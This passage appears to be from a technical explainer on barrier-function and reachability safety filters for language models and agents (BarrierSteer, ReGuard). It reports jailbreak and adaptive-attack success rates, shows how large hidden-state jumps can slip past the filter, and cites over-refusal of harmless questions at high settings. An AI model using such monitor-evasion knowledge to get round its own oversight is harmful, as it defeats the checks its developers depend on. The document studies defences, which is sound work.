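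The assumed dynamics are ż = u. The model's own step from one token to the next, u_p = z_t − z_{t−1}, is the proposed input. When h(z_t) is negative, the filter looks for the input u closest to u_p that satisfies

∇h(z_t)·u ≥ −α·h(z_t),

and it replaces z_t with z_{t−1} + u. This is a quadratic program with one inequality, so the explicit formula applies. The correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, while SaP takes 191 milliseconds with 100 optimisation steps.

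The theorem covers several classifiers merged by a smooth minimum. It states that the corrected step satisfies the barrier condition for the merged function, so the merged safe set is locally forward invariant and any violation shrinks exponentially. This also requires the merged gradient to be nonzero wherever the filter has to act, but the theorem does not assume that. The gradients of two classifiers can cancel if they point in opposite directions, as with the car squeezed between two others.

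### What the theorem guarantees

BarrierSteer puts no limit on its input u. Since ż = u, the input can make ḣ as large as needed wherever the gradient of h is nonzero. Every smooth function with a nonzero gradient is therefore a CBF, and every state is recoverable, as it is for a car with unlimited brakes.

A useless classifier can satisfy the CBF condition as well as a good one. For example, the first entry of the hidden state is a valid CBF, and the theorem proves that the filter can keep it positive. A classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels would also qualify, as long as its gradient is nonzero. The guarantee covers a region that a network has learned, and how that region relates to harmful text depends entirely on the training data. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the learned functions capture the intended safety property, and that it applies to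 hidden states and not to the worst-case text.

Verifying the network, as researchers do for neural barriers in robotics, would not close this gap, because a verifier needs a description of the failure set, and nobody can describe the hidden states that lead to harmful text except by collecting examples.

The dynamics ż = u are also a rough approximation. After the filter changes the hidden state, the remaining layers turn it into a token, and the next hidden state depends on that token and everything before it. The equation leaves this out and treats the filter as able to move the hidden state to any value at each step.

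Large jumps between tokens can also carry the state into an unsafe region without triggering the filter. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, x and y, and the unsafe ones filled a disc of radius 1 around the origin, so that h = x² + y² − 1. The model moves from the safe state (−1.1, 0) to the unsafe state (0.5, 0), a step of u_p = (1.6, 0). At the new state, h = −0.75 and ∇h = (1, 0), so ∇h·u_p = 1.6. With α = 0.01, the condition requires only 0.0075, so the filter changes nothing and the state remains in the unsafe disc. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that ż = u approximates each step well, but Tran and colleagues do not report how far real hidden states move between tokens compared with the width of the unsafe regions.

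### How well BarrierSteer worked

The guarantee is weak, so the case for BarrierSteer depends mainly on its test results. The tests used nine methods of tricking a model into answering harmful requests, with 80 requests kept out of the training data. They also included an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless questions and how many GSM8K school mathematics problems it solved.

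| Model | Nine attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless questions refused | Mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

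The training data also came from the nine attacks, so the near-zero results show that the classifier works on new requests but don't establish that it works on new kinds of attack. The training data did not include the adaptive attack, which still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. That result varied by ±23 points between runs, more than the 17-point improvement.

With BarrierSteer, Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score fell by nearly half. The score was between 12.4 and 13.1 with SaP and two methods that push the hidden state in a fixed direction, and it was still 13.0 when BarrierSteer used an α ten times smaller. These results suggest the loss comes from something the steering methods share, not from the barrier condition. Tran and colleagues describe mathematics performance as maintained, which fits the other three models.

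The filter acts only outside the safe set, where a larger α requires a faster return to it. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. But at α = 1 the model refused 77% of harmless questions, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. In control engineering, α sets how early a filter starts to act and leaves the safe set unchanged, whereas here it sets the tradeoff between stopping attacks and keeping the model useful.

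Tran and colleagues also trained 14 separate barrier functions, each on one category of risk, such as requests that threaten privacy. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts without a filter, 4.7% on average with a single barrier function and 0.9% with all 14 merged. A function trained on one category therefore helps with others. The merged filter allowed 2.9% when linear classifiers replaced the neural networks, so the curved boundaries help. Another learned classifier labeled the answers as harmful or harmless, and these figures include its mistakes.

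### Reachability in hidden states

BarrierSteer's classifier evaluates the current hidden state. Reachability analysis would estimate how close the rest of the text will come to harm if the filter steers as well as it can, just as the car's value function gives the smallest future gap rather than the current one. Sathwik Karnik and Somil Bansal, one of the inventors of DeepReach, apply this idea to hidden states in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025). Tran and colleagues list their method among those that need computationally intensive optimisation or search while the model is writing.

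A value function could in principle predict a harmful answer before the first harmful word. But no formula gives the dynamics of hidden states, so the function has to be learned from examples of generated text. As with a learned value function for a quadrotor, its accuracy on samples does not amount to a proof. A classifier or person also still has to decide which texts count as failures, as with BarrierSteer's labels.

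### Why refusing to act can be unsafe

A guardrail is a program that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and usually blocks the output when it finds something dangerous. This works if the danger lies in the text itself, because blocking the text removes the danger. But when the model is controlling something, the world keeps changing after the output is blocked, so harm can still occur.

Suppose an agent is driving the car towards the wall at 20 m/s and is 45 m away. The car needs 40 m to stop, so it can still avoid a crash. The agent proposes to accelerate, and the guardrail blocks the command without replacing it. A second later the car has coasted to 25 m from the wall, and a crash is certain. The agent with the rented servers can fail in the same way. With $100 and 20 servers, it must close 5 servers every hour from now on. If a guardrail blocks its action for one hour, it has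 $60 left and still runs 20 servers, which cost $100 to wind down.

A refusal is a control input like any other, so it is safe only if the next state is recoverable. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) starts from this observation. When its guardrail, ReGuard, rejects the agent's proposed action, a fallback policy supplies a safe one.

### Taking the outside world as the state

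If a language model sends commands to a machine with known dynamics and a measured state, an ordinary safety filter can check those commands, and the usual theorems apply. Du and Chan point out that letting a language model set a controller's parameters loses guarantees that other learning-based predictive controllers keep. ReGuard is meant for cases where the guardrail, like the agent, receives only a text description.

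Pandya and colleagues distinguish the true state of the world from the agent's internal state z, which the agent computes from recent descriptions and its own past actions. The control input is the agent's output, a string of tokens such as "steer left", which a program turns into a movement of the steering wheel. If the agent only advises a human driver, the driver's reaction is part of the dynamics. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes, not by the agent's words. For a shopping assistant, the margin ℓ could be the customer's bank balance minus a month's living costs.

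Pandya and colleagues train a language model as a guardrail that estimates Q(z, a), the Hamilton-Jacobi reachability value of taking action a in state z. The guardrail allows the agent's action if its Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. The same network serves as both the monitor and the fallback policy, and it can guard different agents without access to their weights.

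An exact Q would give the largest safe set and the least restrictive filter. The trained network differs from it partly because training averages over possible next states, so it doesn't guard against the worst case. If an action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, the guardrail accepts it because the average is 4, despite a 10% chance of failure. A description may also fit several true states, such as a road with or without a car behind the bend. Pandya and colleagues note that a robust version would have to keep all of these states out of the failure set, but they work with a single estimate.

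The training equation also includes a discount factor γ:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s⁺) + γ·min{ ℓ(s⁺), max over a⁺ of Q(z⁺, a⁺) },

where s is the true state and the plus sign marks the next step. Without the discount, the equation has false solutions, like the constant −1000 that satisfied the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. With it, repeated updates converge to a single solution, which standard learning programs need.

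The discount makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is 1 for the next n steps and −1 from then on, whatever the agent does. The discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive for n ≥ 7, so the guardrail would treat a state as safe even though failure is certain after seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the same error occurs for n ≥ 69.

### ReGuard's results

Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard in simulations of driving, online shopping and advice to a driver. In the driving simulation, the text state consisted of nearly 380,000 numbers, whereas the state of the car approaching a wall consists of only two. ReGuard succeeded in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter that received the true state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. Working from text therefore accounts for about a third of ReGuard's failures, and the rest occur even with the true state.

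The monitor recognised only 56% of unsafe actions. The induction behind safety filters requires a monitor that never accepts an action from which the fallback cannot recover. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, it catches five unsafe proposals in a row about 5.5% of the time. ReGuard can still be useful, because in a moving car a learned fallback that works most of the time is better than a refusal. But its success rates are measured, and no theorem bounds how often it fails.

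The shopping test had only eight starting conditions. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded in seven of them (87.5%). One more success or failure would change either score by 12.5 points, so the test is too small to show a benefit.

None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026. CBF-LLM ran on an eight-billion-parameter model, and BarrierSteer steered models with up to nine billion parameters. Tran and colleagues cite other work that uses hidden-state classifiers to detect unsafe answers in frontier models, but they leave steering such models to future research. Filters on hidden states need access to a model's activations, so only its developer could install them on a closed model. ReGuard needs only the agent's proposed actions and the descriptions it receives, so independent researchers could test it on newer agents.
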